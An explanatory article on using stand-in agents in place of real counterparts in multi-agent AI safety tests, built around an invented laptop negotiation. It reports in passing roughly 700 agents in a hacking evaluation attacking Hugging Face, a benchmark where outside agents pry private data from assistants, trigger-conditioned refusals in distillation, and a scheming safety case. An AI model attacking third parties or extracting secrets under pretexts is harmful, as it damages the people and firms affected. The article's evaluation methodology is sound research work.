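# Can one AI model stand in for another in multi-agent safety tests?

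## What a stand-in is and why multi-agent safety tests use them

An AI agent is a system that works on a task by acting, observing the result and acting again. In most current agents, a large language model decides each step, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses this repeating cycle to distinguish an agent from a model answering a single prompt. Agents that can affect what the others do or know form a multi-agent system, which can behave in ways that no single agent's design fully predicts.

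A multi-agent safety test puts agents together and records how often something harmful happens. The tested agent is the one whose safety the test measures, including its model, instructions, tools and memory. The counterpart is the agent it will meet in real use. Testers often can't get access to the counterpart, or have good reasons to leave it out, so they replace it with something easier to run, called a stand-in.

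### A buying agent and a selling agent

In an invented example, a company has an agent buy laptops. It tells the agent that it may pay at most $900 each and that this limit is confidential. The agent negotiates in writing with another vendor's selling agent, which sends 30 messages, and the buying agent answers each one. The harm occurs if the buying agent reveals its limit in one of those answers, because a seller who knows the buyer would pay $900 has little reason to accept $780. The company wants to know how often this will happen before it deploys the agent. The buying agent is the tested agent, and the selling agent is the counterpart.

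Half of this arrangement already exists. Reid and colleagues note that agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within preset limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Researchers who study bargaining between language models use the same kind of hidden number, which they call a reservation price, the worst price at which a party would still make a deal. The instructions in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) give each agent a reservation price and tell it that the other agent will not see it. *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark, comes closer to the harm itself. An assistant plans a trip, a property purchase or an insurance policy by talking with an outside agent over several turns, and the outside agent tries to draw out private information under plausible pretexts. Across seven models, these privacy attacks succeeded between 37 and 88 percent of the time.

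The negotiation over laptops is a closed loop, an ongoing interaction in which each agent's actions change what the others see next. If the selling agent asks about the budget in its fourth message, the buying agent's reply affects the selling agent's fifth message, which in turn affects the rest of the negotiation. A questionnaire is not a closed loop, because its fifth question stays the same whatever the answer to the fourth.

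Multi-agent tests can use self-play, in which all the agents run on the same model, cross-play, in which they run on different models or on models that developers trained separately, or both. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) uses both. Nine language models bargain over consumer goods for up to 30 rounds, and each plays buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Of the 81 pairings, 9 are self-play and 72 are cross-play. Self-play doesn't always involve a stand-in, since two companies may well build their agents on the same commercial model. But even then, the other company's agent has its own instructions and tools, which a bare copy of the model lacks.

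### The kinds of stand-in

Testers have used or proposed quite different things to fill the counterpart's place:

- A copy of the tested model: the model behind the buying agent also plays the seller, much as copies of one Claude model met each other in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).
- A prompted emulation: testers instruct some other model to behave like the vendor's selling agent.
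- A trained clone: testers train a model on the selling agent's outputs, for instance its messages from past negotiations.
- An older or smaller relative: an earlier version of the counterpart's model, or a cheaper one from the same developer.
- A scripted partner: a program makes the seller's decisions by rules that the testers wrote.
- A fitted surrogate: a small statistical model predicts the selling agent's next action without calling a language model.

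These stand-ins require very different amounts of knowledge about the counterpart. A company can use a copy of its own model without knowing anything about the vendor's agent, but training a clone or fitting a surrogate requires recordings of that agent, usually many.

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) explains that a fitted surrogate may accurately predict recordings held back from fitting and still fail to replace an agent in a running population, because its own actions change the inputs it encounters. In the laptop example, the recordings contain only situations that the real selling agent's actions led to. A surrogate that opens a little too high, or concedes a little too early, soon ends up in negotiations unlike any in the recordings, where it has no data to support its predictions.

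### Why testers use them

The most obvious reason to use a stand-in is to save money. One negotiation in the example takes 60 calls to a language model, 30 on each side. If the buying agent leaks its limit once in a thousand negotiations, the company would have to run 10,000 negotiations, or 600,000 calls, to see about ten leaks. Using a scripted seller would eliminate half of those calls.

The computation required grows quickly when testers also vary the models. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models leak personal information to each other in conversation, pairing seven sender models with five receiver models. Generating the dialogues took about 88,200 GPU-hours, or roughly ten years on a single graphics processor, even though the study used open models of modest size and no conversation ran longer than six turns. Adding agents to a test increases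 the computation further, because the number of possible system states multiplies with each one. Runs from the same starting point can also end differently, so testers must repeat every condition many times.

That randomness is also why testers care about repeatability. If the buying agent does worse this month than last, the cause may be the agent itself, luck, or a vendor's update to the model playing the seller. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *TERMS-Bench* that when one language model negotiates against another, as is usual, the result mixes the tested agent's skill with its opponent's variability. They use a scripted opponent instead. At the start of each negotiation, their program draws a private price limit, urgency and bargaining stance for the opponent. Fixed probabilities then govern the opponent's offers and its decisions to accept or walk away. All 13 agents in the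 study faced the same 1,800 episodes. Because the evaluators know the opponent's hidden limit and rules, they can also work out how a near-ideal negotiator would have done, which nobody can do when the opponent is a commercial model.

Scripting gives testers a lot of control, but no vendor deploys this scripted opponent. Zhang and colleagues partly address this problem with six families of scripted opponent, including an erratic one and one that bargains aggressively. Even so, none of these scripts may resemble the seller that a given company will face.

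Often the company has to use a stand-in because the counterpart belongs to someone else. It cannot inspect another firm's agent or move it into a sandbox, the isolated environment where testers normally run such experiments. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms bring their agents to a shared testing environment. Where no such arrangement exists, they advise a firm to simulate a range of plausible counterparties, which may be further instances of its own agent. They warn that such a test has less validity, by which they mean how well a test result predicts behaviour in deployment. Sometimes even a willing partner could not provide the real counterpart. The vendor's next agent may run on a model that its developer has not released, or the agent may not exist yet, as with the suppliers who still negotiate in person. And a company that lets its agent deal with anyone on the open internet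 does not know in advance who the counterpart will be.

Finally, a test against live systems can do real damage. A trial negotiation on a real marketplace may end in a binding order, which the buyer cannot cancel on its own. In the laptop example, the vendor would keep any information leaked to its actual agent during a test. The damage can also go well beyond lost bargaining power. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on a hacking evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which drew on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from this and two other recent incidents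 that safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups. This is a reason to test agents together, and to do so in a closed environment.

### How the finding depends on the partner

There are good reasons to use a stand-in, and the company with the laptops will probably have to. It will then learn how its buying agent behaves with the stand-in. Let $A$ be the tested agent, $B$ the counterpart, $S$ the stand-in and $E$ the environment (the goods, the market, the tools and the rules of the negotiation). Let $r(A,B,E)$ be the probability that the harm occurs in one run. The company needs to know $r(A,B,E)$, but its test measures $r(A,S,E)$. The central question is under what conditions a finding about $r(A,S,E)$ is also true of $r(A,B,E)$.

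It is tempting to think that the two must be close, since the buying agent is exactly the same in both. A look at how a negotiation comes about shows why they need not be. Let $b_k$ be the seller's $k$-th message, $a_k$ the buyer's answer to it, and $h_k$ everything that the two have written before. In a fixed environment, the probability of a particular negotiation from beginning to end is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{30} B(b_k \mid h_k)\; A(a_k \mid h_k, b_k),$$

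where $B(b_k \mid h_k)$ is the chance that the seller writes that message at that point, and $A(a_k \mid h_k, b_k)$ the chance that the buyer gives that answer. Putting the stand-in in the seller's place replaces every $B$ with an $S$ and leaves every $A$ alone. The buying agent would still respond in the same way to the same conversation. But it will now find itself in different conversations, and the harm may occur in only a few of them.

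Suppose, again hypothetically, that the buying agent reveals its limit only after a seller has asked for it three times and then announced a deadline. If the real selling agent does this in one negotiation out of five, the true leak rate is 20 percent. A stand-in that asks only once will produce a leak rate of zero, however many times the test is run. A stand-in much pushier than the real seller would cause the opposite error, making an adequate buying agent look unsafe.

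Simulation can still be useful. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulated a model's use before its release and obtained informative estimates of how often it would later misbehave. Their simulations remained informative even when they started from public collections of chats instead of the developer's private records. However, they were not replacing another company's agent, and that replacement causes the problem here.

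Experiments can measure how much the partner matters, and results so far differ. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which agents haggled over the belongings of 69 employees. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When an Opus agent was selling, the average price was $24.18 against a Haiku buyer and $18.63 against an Opus buyer. Part of that gap may reflect differences in the goods sold. Among items that sold at least twice across the four runs of the market, Anthropic estimated that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, where the mean price was about $20. That is a sizeable effect for a swap between two models from one developer. A tester who had used Haiku as a cheap stand-in for an Opus buyer would have overestimated what the seller could get. The choice of model mattered more than instructions to bargain aggressively,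 which had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic took the owners' asking prices into account.

The experiment on personal information suggests the opposite. Sharma and colleagues measured what share of the details that a sender should have kept private came out in the conversation. Averaged over senders, this share was between 0.023 and 0.026 for each of the five receivers. It varied far more by sender, from an average of 0.009 for one Llama model to 0.040 for one Qwen model. Based on these averages, a tester could have swapped one receiver for another with little effect on the result.

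That result may not hold for the laptop negotiation. The sender always opened the conversation, and for almost every model leakage peaked in the first turn or two, so much of the information was probably revealed before the receiver could have much influence. The receivers also had no instructions to extract secrets, whereas a selling agent profits from learning the buyer's limit and has 30 messages to try to find it out. An average over senders can also hide differences between particular pairings. Sharma and colleagues found the lowest leakage where sender and receiver ran on the same model. If that pattern held for buying agents, a company that tested its agent only against a copy of itself would underestimate the leak rate.

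## Deciding which finding must carry over and how close the stand-in must be

How close a stand-in must be depends on what the company wants to conclude from the test. A stand-in that is too pushy exaggerates the leak rate, but it can still show that the buying agent is capable of leaking its limit. The company should decide which finding it needs before choosing a stand-in. Safety tests produce five kinds of finding.

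| Finding | In the laptop example | What the stand-in must get right |
|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen | The buying agent revealed its limit in at least one run | The messages leading up to the leak must be ones the real seller might send |
| How often it happens | The agent leaks in 1 percent of negotiations | Messages that affect leaking must come up about as often as with the real seller |
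| Which tested agent is safer | Agent X leaks less often than agent Y | Its errors must not reverse the order of the two agents |
| A fix helps | A new instruction lowers the leak rate | It must cause leaks in the same ways as the real seller |
| A failure does not happen | The agent does not leak | It must try everything that the real seller could do to cause a leak |

A stand-in usually doesn't have to be as accurate for comparing two agents as for measuring a rate, because an error that affects both agents equally cancels out. In robotics, for example, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared eight versions of a robot's control system, using a video-generating model in place of the physical world. The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, but the eight versions still ranked in the right order.

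A stand-in's errors don't cancel out when the agents being compared have different weaknesses. Suppose agent X gives up its limit when a seller announces a deadline, and agent Y does so when a seller keeps asking. A stand-in that asks repeatedly but never sets a deadline will make X look safer than Y, even if the real seller relies on deadlines and never asks twice.

Forecasts for OpenAI's models predicted the direction of a change more reliably than the rate of a behaviour. Williams and colleagues took the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases where a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. Their predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error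 for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 35.2.

Even choosing the better of two models can be hard. When Williams and colleagues used public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, they chose correctly 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Their task was easier than the laptop company's, because each test covered only one reply and nothing had to imitate a user reacting to the new model.

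Testing a fix means comparing an agent with its own earlier version. The two versions probably share most of their weaknesses, so errors from using the stand-in are more likely to cancel out. But developers often find a fix by studying runs with the stand-in, so they may fix only the weaknesses it exposes. If they tell a buying agent to refuse repeated questions about its budget, the leaks may disappear from the test. That instruction won't help against a real seller who names one price after another and watches which ones the agent rejects.

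### Why failures carry over more easily than clean results

Suppose the buying agent reveals its limit in its 17th message to a stand-in. The record of that negotiation contains everything the agent had read up to then, so testers can return the agent to that point 100 times and count the leaks. If it leaks 40 times, its chance of leaking there is about 40 percent, whoever is on the other side. (This assumes that nothing else the agent sees, such as the other party's name, differs between the test and real use.)

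It is still uncertain whether the real seller would ever bring the agent to that point. If it did so in one negotiation out of 20, those negotiations alone would produce an overall leak rate of 2 percent. Anyone who dismisses the failure has to argue that the real seller would not send such messages. That argument is sometimes fair, such as when the stand-in has quoted internal emails that no outside seller could have. It is weaker if the agent will deal with anyone on the open internet, because some seller will probably try the same thing eventually.

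Testers can conclude much less from a clean result. If the stand-in never announced a deadline, nobody has observed how the buying agent responds to one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that a test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of inputs it contained. Unless something links those inputs to the ones in deployment, the test puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the agent may fail only in situations that are very rare in the test but very common in real use.

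Clean results can still be strong evidence about the test itself. Suppose the leak rate against one particular stand-in is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean runs favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is stronger evidence than a single leak in 520 runs would be. The asymmetry appears only when the company draws a conclusion about a different partner.

### How small differences add up

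For a leak rate, the company needs to know how much error a given difference between the two sellers can cause. The usual measure of that difference is total variation distance. If $B(m \mid h)$ and $S(m \mid h)$ are the probabilities that the real seller and the stand-in send message $m$ after the history $h$, the distance between them at that point is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_m \left| B(m \mid h) - S(m \mid h) \right|.$$

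The distance between the two message distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no message in common. If the real seller asks about the budget with probability 0.50 and the stand-in with probability 0.52, and both otherwise make the same offer, the distance is 0.02.

Now suppose that the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ after every history that the negotiation can reach. Then for any outcome, including a leak, the probabilities with the two sellers after $T$ seller messages satisfy

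$$\left| r(A,B,E) - r(A,S,E) \right| \;\le\; 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T \;\le\; T\varepsilon.$$

To see why, we can imagine running both negotiations side by side, using the same random numbers in both wherever possible. In the budget-question example, we draw a whole number from 1 to 100. Both sellers ask the question if the number is 50 or less, and neither asks it if the number is above 52. They send different messages only if the number is 51 or 52, which happens with probability 0.02, exactly the distance between the two sellers.

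Such a pairing, called a maximal coupling, exists for any two distributions, and *Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling* (2025) gives a formal statement. Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, uses this kind of coupling. A small model drafts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a larger model accepts or rejects each token. *TVP* (2026) notes that the probability of acceptance is one minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions at that point.

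While the two negotiations are identical, the buying agent has read the same messages in both, so it can give the same answer in both. The negotiations can first differ only at a seller message, and the chance of this is at most $\varepsilon$ at each one. They are still identical after $T$ seller messages with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, and if they never differ, they have the same outcome. The two leak rates therefore differ by at most the probability that the negotiations differ, which is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$. Adding up the chances at each seller message gives the simpler limit $T\varepsilon$.

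For the laptop negotiation, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $T = 30$, the bound is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 0.45. If the company measured a leak rate of 1 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 46 percent, so the guarantee is useless. To guarantee an error below 0.01, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0003. Even then, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent.

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved that if a model of an environment is accurate enough at each step, any fixed way of acting will earn nearly the same return in the model as in the real environment. They called this the simulation lemma. For the buying agent, the seller is part of the environment, so a stand-in for the seller is a model of that part.

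*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) later showed that the usual proofs overestimate how errors build up. They add a fixed error at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1, the maximum possible probability. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the two distributions still overlap, and found that each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap. They also constructed a case that reaches their bound exactly, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions.

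Their case can be adapted to the laptop example. Suppose the stand-in behaves exactly like the real seller, except that before each message the real seller has a 2 percent chance of using a trick that the stand-in lacks. If the buying agent always falls for the trick and never leaks otherwise, a test with the stand-in will find no leaks, even though the true chance of a leak over 30 seller messages is 45 percent. The stand-in would still do very well in a comparison of individual messages, because it matches the real seller 98 percent of the time.

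Earlier research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, found a related effect. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert. The bound grows with the square of the task's length because the learner, like a fitted surrogate, changes the situations it later faces. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. A longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to affect.

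The bound for the laptops grows only in proportion to length because it concerns a single event, whether the agent leaks at all. If the company instead counted how many of the agent's 30 replies contained confidential information, then by the same argument the average count could be wrong by almost 8 with $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

### Why the real error can be much smaller

The bound assumes the worst about every negotiation that separates, namely that it leaks with one seller and not with the other. Usually most of them will end without a leak in both cases. Let $d$ be the share of negotiations that separate, and let $\ell_B$ and $\ell_S$ be the leak rates among them with the real seller and the stand-in. The negotiations that stay identical contribute equally to both totals, which leaves

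$$r(A,B,E) - r(A,S,E) = d\,(\ell_B - \ell_S).$$

If 45 percent of negotiations separate, and the leak rates among those are 1.2 and 0.8 percent, the error is 0.18 percentage points, which is 1/250 of the bound. So a stand-in can give a good estimate of the leak rate even if its messages are quite different from the real seller's, as long as the differences have little to do with leaking.

Total variation distance is also stricter than most tests need. It treats "Would $850 work?" and "Could you do $850?" as completely different messages, so the distance between two unrelated language models may be close to 1 even when they bargain in the same way. If the buying agent's behaviour depends only on the prices, questions and deadlines in the messages, testers can compare how often these occur and ignore the wording. They would need to check that assumption, for instance by rephrasing the seller's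 messages to see whether the buying agent behaves differently.

They should be more careful about accepting messages that are merely close, such as offers within a dollar of the real seller's. The proof requires the two negotiations to be identical until they diverge, so it doesn't cover small differences that are present from the start. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, a copy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if they are small on the expert's own data. Small errors probably matter less in bargaining than in steering, but testers shouldn't assume so.

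The proof depends only on the first difference between the stand-in and the real seller, so the stand-in has to be accurate in fewer situations than the bound suggests, namely those that the buying agent and the real seller actually produce together. The average distance over those situations can therefore replace the maximum over all reachable histories, which gives a limit of $T$ times the average. How the stand-in behaves after the first difference doesn't affect the bound, which already counts those negotiations as full errors. It does affect the actual error, which for fitted surrogates is best measured in a running interaction.

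Testers can rarely find out what $\varepsilon$ is. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) define a form of imitation that requires closeness in every possible context. They call this a very strong requirement and say there is no good way to test it, since there may be infinitely many contexts. Averaging over real negotiations avoids that problem, but it requires recordings of this buying agent with this seller, and a company that could make many of those would have little need for a stand-in. A company that can make only a few would do better to use them to estimate the error in the leak rate directly.

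The bound is still useful for planning a test. It shows that agreement on 98 percent of messages guarantees very little over a long negotiation, and that shorter interactions are safer to simulate. With five seller messages instead of 30, the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 gives a bound of about 0.10. It also suggests that work on the stand-in should focus on the rare messages that could cause a leak, even if this makes its ordinary small talk less convincing.

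### What 300 clean runs establish

So far the leak rates have been exact, but a company has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. If it sees no leaks, it can use the rule of three, which says that when an event hasn't occurred in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. After 300 negotiations without a leak, the upper limit for the leak rate is about 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 300 without leaking.

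This limit applies only to negotiations with the stand-in the company used. For the real seller, the limit must also include the possible error from using the stand-in. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the guaranteed limit is about 46 percent after 300 clean runs and still about 45 percent after 30,000, because more runs reduce only the error from chance.

What counts as a single trial also matters. Kaur warns that when testers adapt each attempt to the last, the whole sequence is one trial. By that reasoning, 300 negotiations with 30 seller messages each are 300 trials, not 9,000. They may provide less information than 300 independent trials if they resemble one another. Suppose the company uses 12 scenarios and runs each 25 times. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario, the standard correction Kaur describes makes the 300 runs about as informative as 88 independent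 ones.

Comparisons between agents don't require as close a stand-in, but they need far more runs. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 trials per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 1 percent failure rate and a 0.5 percent one. A company that tests a fix on 300 negotiations will probably miss an improvement of that size, however close its stand-in is.

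The company needs more than clean runs to claim that a failure does not happen. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests when it argued that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities. The review points out that engineers in other fields support such claims with several types of evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and the reasoning behind a design. For the laptops, the company could keep the limit out of the buying agent's instructions and have a separate program approve or reject the final price. The agent then could not quote the limit to any seller, because it would never have seen it. A seller might still work out the limit by watching which deals the program rejects, so the company would have to test for that separately.

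## Building a stand-in by prompt, persona or training

Once a company has decided what it wants to learn from the test, it needs a stand-in for the seller. To build a prompted emulation, it chooses a base model, writes instructions, connects tools and memory, and perhaps adds examples of the real seller's messages. To build a trained clone, it also trains the base model.

### The base model

The easiest plan is to give any capable model the seller's profile. Whether this works depends on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the profile and how much from the underlying model. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) measured both in a simulated social network.

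The personas came from real agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Each simulated agent's instructions contained a Moltbook agent's display name, self-written bio and up to five old posts. The instructions did not name the base model. The agents ran on five models from different developers, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. In each of 100 steps, about 30 percent of the agents read a feed and then wrote a post or a comment.

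Roytburg and Ippolito kept each persona on one model within a run but switched it between models across the 214 runs. They could then work out how much of the variation in comments per post came from the model and how much from the persona.

| Models in the mix | Agents | Runs | Variance explained by base model | Variance explained by persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20 | 100 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
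| Three | 30 | 90 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 40 | 24 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

On average, a persona received 11.5 comments per post when it ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when it ran on Mistral's Magistral-Small. With four models in the mix, predicting engagement from persona was less accurate than guessing the average for agents left out of the fit. The rising influence of the base model may partly reflect which models were present. All the four-model runs included both gpt-oss, which drew the most comments, and Magistral, which drew the fewest. About half of the smaller mixtures had no gpt-oss agents.

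The base model also affected the wording. A simple classifier was 92 percent accurate at identifying which of the five models had written a text, and 33 percent accurate at identifying which of 43 personas the model had been given. Guessing would give 20 percent for the model and 2.3 percent for the persona, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the personas did have a clear effect. But the classifier still identified the model 90 percent of the time when it had never seen the persona. When Roytburg and Ippolito compared the average wording of each combination of model and persona, the closest match was the same model with a different persona in 92 percent of cases.

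A model given the selling agent's profile will therefore probably still write much like itself. How much this distorts a leak rate depends on what the buying agent responds to. In the social network, the base model and the persona added almost nothing to the prediction of engagement once the analysis included the style and length of the posts. The models attracted comments through what they wrote, and a short profile did not make different models write alike.

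The study is limited as evidence about safety tests because its models were small by current commercial standards, at 20 to 32 billion parameters, and because Roytburg and Ippolito measured engagement, not harm. They also didn't compare the simulated agents with the originals on Moltbook, so the results show how much models differ under the same profile, but not how closely any of them matches the agent the profile describes. The results also depended on the environment, as agents running on the model Qwen no longer favoured posts by gpt-oss when every agent saw the same ranked feed, with no randomness.

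### Instructions and examples

Instructions carry over better when they name concrete actions. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) gave ten personas to three models and had them play three investigation games. The games offered the same four types of action but had different stories, about a disease, a computer fault and a theft. The story had a much larger effect than the persona on how the agents gathered information, and a classifier trained to recognise personas in one game did barely better than chance in another.

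Some personas did keep a recognisable style. One that "prefers learning through conversation" led agents to talk to more characters, since talking was one of the four actions. A persona that favoured high-level patterns had no stable effect because it didn't correspond to any particular action. Wang and colleagues then reworded a persona that had carried over well, replacing concrete words with abstract ones but keeping the psychological content, and its consistency across games fell by 95 percent.

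For the laptop negotiation, this suggests writing "open at $980, ask about the budget by the third message and concede $10 at a time" instead of "be a tough but friendly negotiator". To write that, the company has to know what the real seller does.

Asking the emulation to describe itself is a poor way to check whether the instructions worked. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores on a questionnaire but had no detectable effect on how readily they gave up their own answer when a user disagreed. Likewise, a model told to bargain hard may describe itself as a hard bargainer but still concede immediately.

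Examples of past behaviour can work better than descriptions, although the evidence comes from models imitating people. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), showing a model 30 rounds of a person's earlier auction decisions was enough to override its default behaviour. But *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that examples from a different memory task helped little. If this also holds for imitating agents, the company should look for examples from negotiations that resemble its own, with similar goods and order sizes.

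If the company can reach the real seller, the imitating model can also question it directly. Mitropolsky and colleagues' imitation-game prompt lets the imitator interview a "specimen" of the target beforehand, with no time limit. An interview may show the target's tone and habits, but a selling agent is unlikely to reveal its lowest price or the instructions behind it.

Those hidden instructions can greatly affect an agent's behaviour. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 simulated tasks under two sets of instructions. One told the agent that it was trusted to operate independently, and the other warned it to pay attention to safety risks and stay within normal operations. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most models. Two vendors' sellers could therefore behave noticeably differently even if they run on the same model.

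Even a detailed persona may not hold throughout a conversation. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) built five personas from Moltbook posts and had them talk for nine turns while a moderator challenged their positions. A program estimated which persona each of the 44 messages came from. It gave the correct persona an average probability of 0.54, compared with 0.20 by chance. One persona's messages resembled another persona more than its own.

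### Tools and memory

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and controls the model's input at each step. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared coding agents by how often they took each kind of action. The measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The same model in two harnesses gave a divergence of 0.53, about the same as the 0.52 between generations of one model family.

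A company could pick exactly the right base model for its stand-in and still get a quite different agent by using a different harness. Claude 3.5 took about 33 steps per task in one harness and solved 24 percent of the tasks, while in another it took 13 steps and solved 41 percent. The second harness imposed an almost fixed procedure, so two more flexible harnesses would probably differ less.

The real selling agent may be able to check stock, look up past orders and ask a manager to approve a discount. Testers can replace these tools with programs that return invented records, but the stand-in's behaviour then depends on those records. If the invented stock never runs low, the stand-in has no reason to say that only 40 laptops are left.

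Memory can change what harm an agent can do. Suppose the real seller keeps notes on each buyer and tries a slightly higher price with every new order. After five orders it might work out the $900 limit, even though no single negotiation revealed it. A stand-in that starts each negotiation with an empty memory can't do this, so the test will miss the leak. Roytburg and Ippolito gave their agents a recap of recent posts, frequent contacts and replies before each turn. Testers could use a similar recap to give a stand-in the seller's notes, if they know what the seller records.

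### Training a clone

If the company has many recordings, it can train a model to imitate the seller. For each recorded message $b_i$ and the conversation before it, $h_i$, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the message more probable. Over $N$ messages, it minimises the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log S(b_i \mid h_i).$$

With unlimited recordings and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the clone matches the real seller's probabilities after every recorded history. In practice, the recordings are limited, and common behaviour dominates the average loss.

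Suppose the real seller threatens to withdraw its offer in one message out of 1,000, and the clone does so in one out of 10,000. This error adds only about 0.0014 to the loss, while ordinary variation in wording might add 50. If the seller sends 30 messages per negotiation, a hundred recorded negotiations would contain only about three threats to learn from. The real seller would make a threat in 3 percent of negotiations and the clone in 0.3 percent. If the buying agent leaks only after a threat, the test will underestimate the leak rate by a factor of ten.

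Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, give two reasons why a student model trained on a teacher's outputs (a method called distillation) can match the teacher's accuracy and still differ in truthfulness or ethics. The training data may contain few examples of the relevant behaviour, and a smaller student has limited capacity, so it favours the most common patterns. They show that further training on good and bad answers can partly repair such a student. Testers should use that method with care, because it could correct faults of the seller that the clone should reproduce.

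A stand-in trained on another model's outputs can completely fail to learn behaviour that depends on a particular situation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained small teacher models to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as a certain number or made-up word. The teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of the time when the trigger was present, but students trained on their outputs refused only 1.7 percent of the time, no more than models without that training. Some of these students had the same base model as their teacher. Knowledge did carry over, as students of teachers trained on a set of science questions improved their average score from 26 to 31 percent.

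The likely reason is that the teachers' sampled outputs hardly ever showed the refusals. When students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the text it produced, triggered refusals reached 85.5 percent in the best case. But a company negotiating with another firm's agent normally sees only the text. If the seller's agent turns aggressive whenever a buyer mentions a competitor's quote, but no buyer in the recorded negotiations ever did, a clone trained on those recordings will probably stay polite.

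A broad tendency can survive much better, even when the training data has nothing to do with it. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a teacher model, one more willing than the other to risk human harm for a business goal. They had both versions answer the same science and reasoning questions, then trained student models on each version's correct answers. In test scenarios, the cautious teacher's students avoided harm 59 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the student model, compared with 31 and 28 percent for the other teacher's students. The cautious teacher itself avoided harm 56 percent of the time, and the other teacher 25 percent.

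These results fit with the failed transfer of triggered refusals, because a general attitude to risk slightly changes the choice of words in many answers, while a triggered behaviour appears only with its trigger. Tang and Yen found that the two teachers would have chosen different words at about 2 percent of positions. Leaving these positions out of training reduced the difference between the students by 59 percent for one model and 29 percent for another. But the transfer wasn't reliable. With a teacher from a different model family, it was weaker, and in one student it was almost absent. The experiment is also weak evidence on whether refusals carry over, because the two teachers refused harmful requests about equally often.

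Training can also damage the student's existing safety behaviour. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. In the laptop test, a clone might agree to issue a false invoice that the real seller would refuse to issue, and the company would see collusion that would not happen in deployment.

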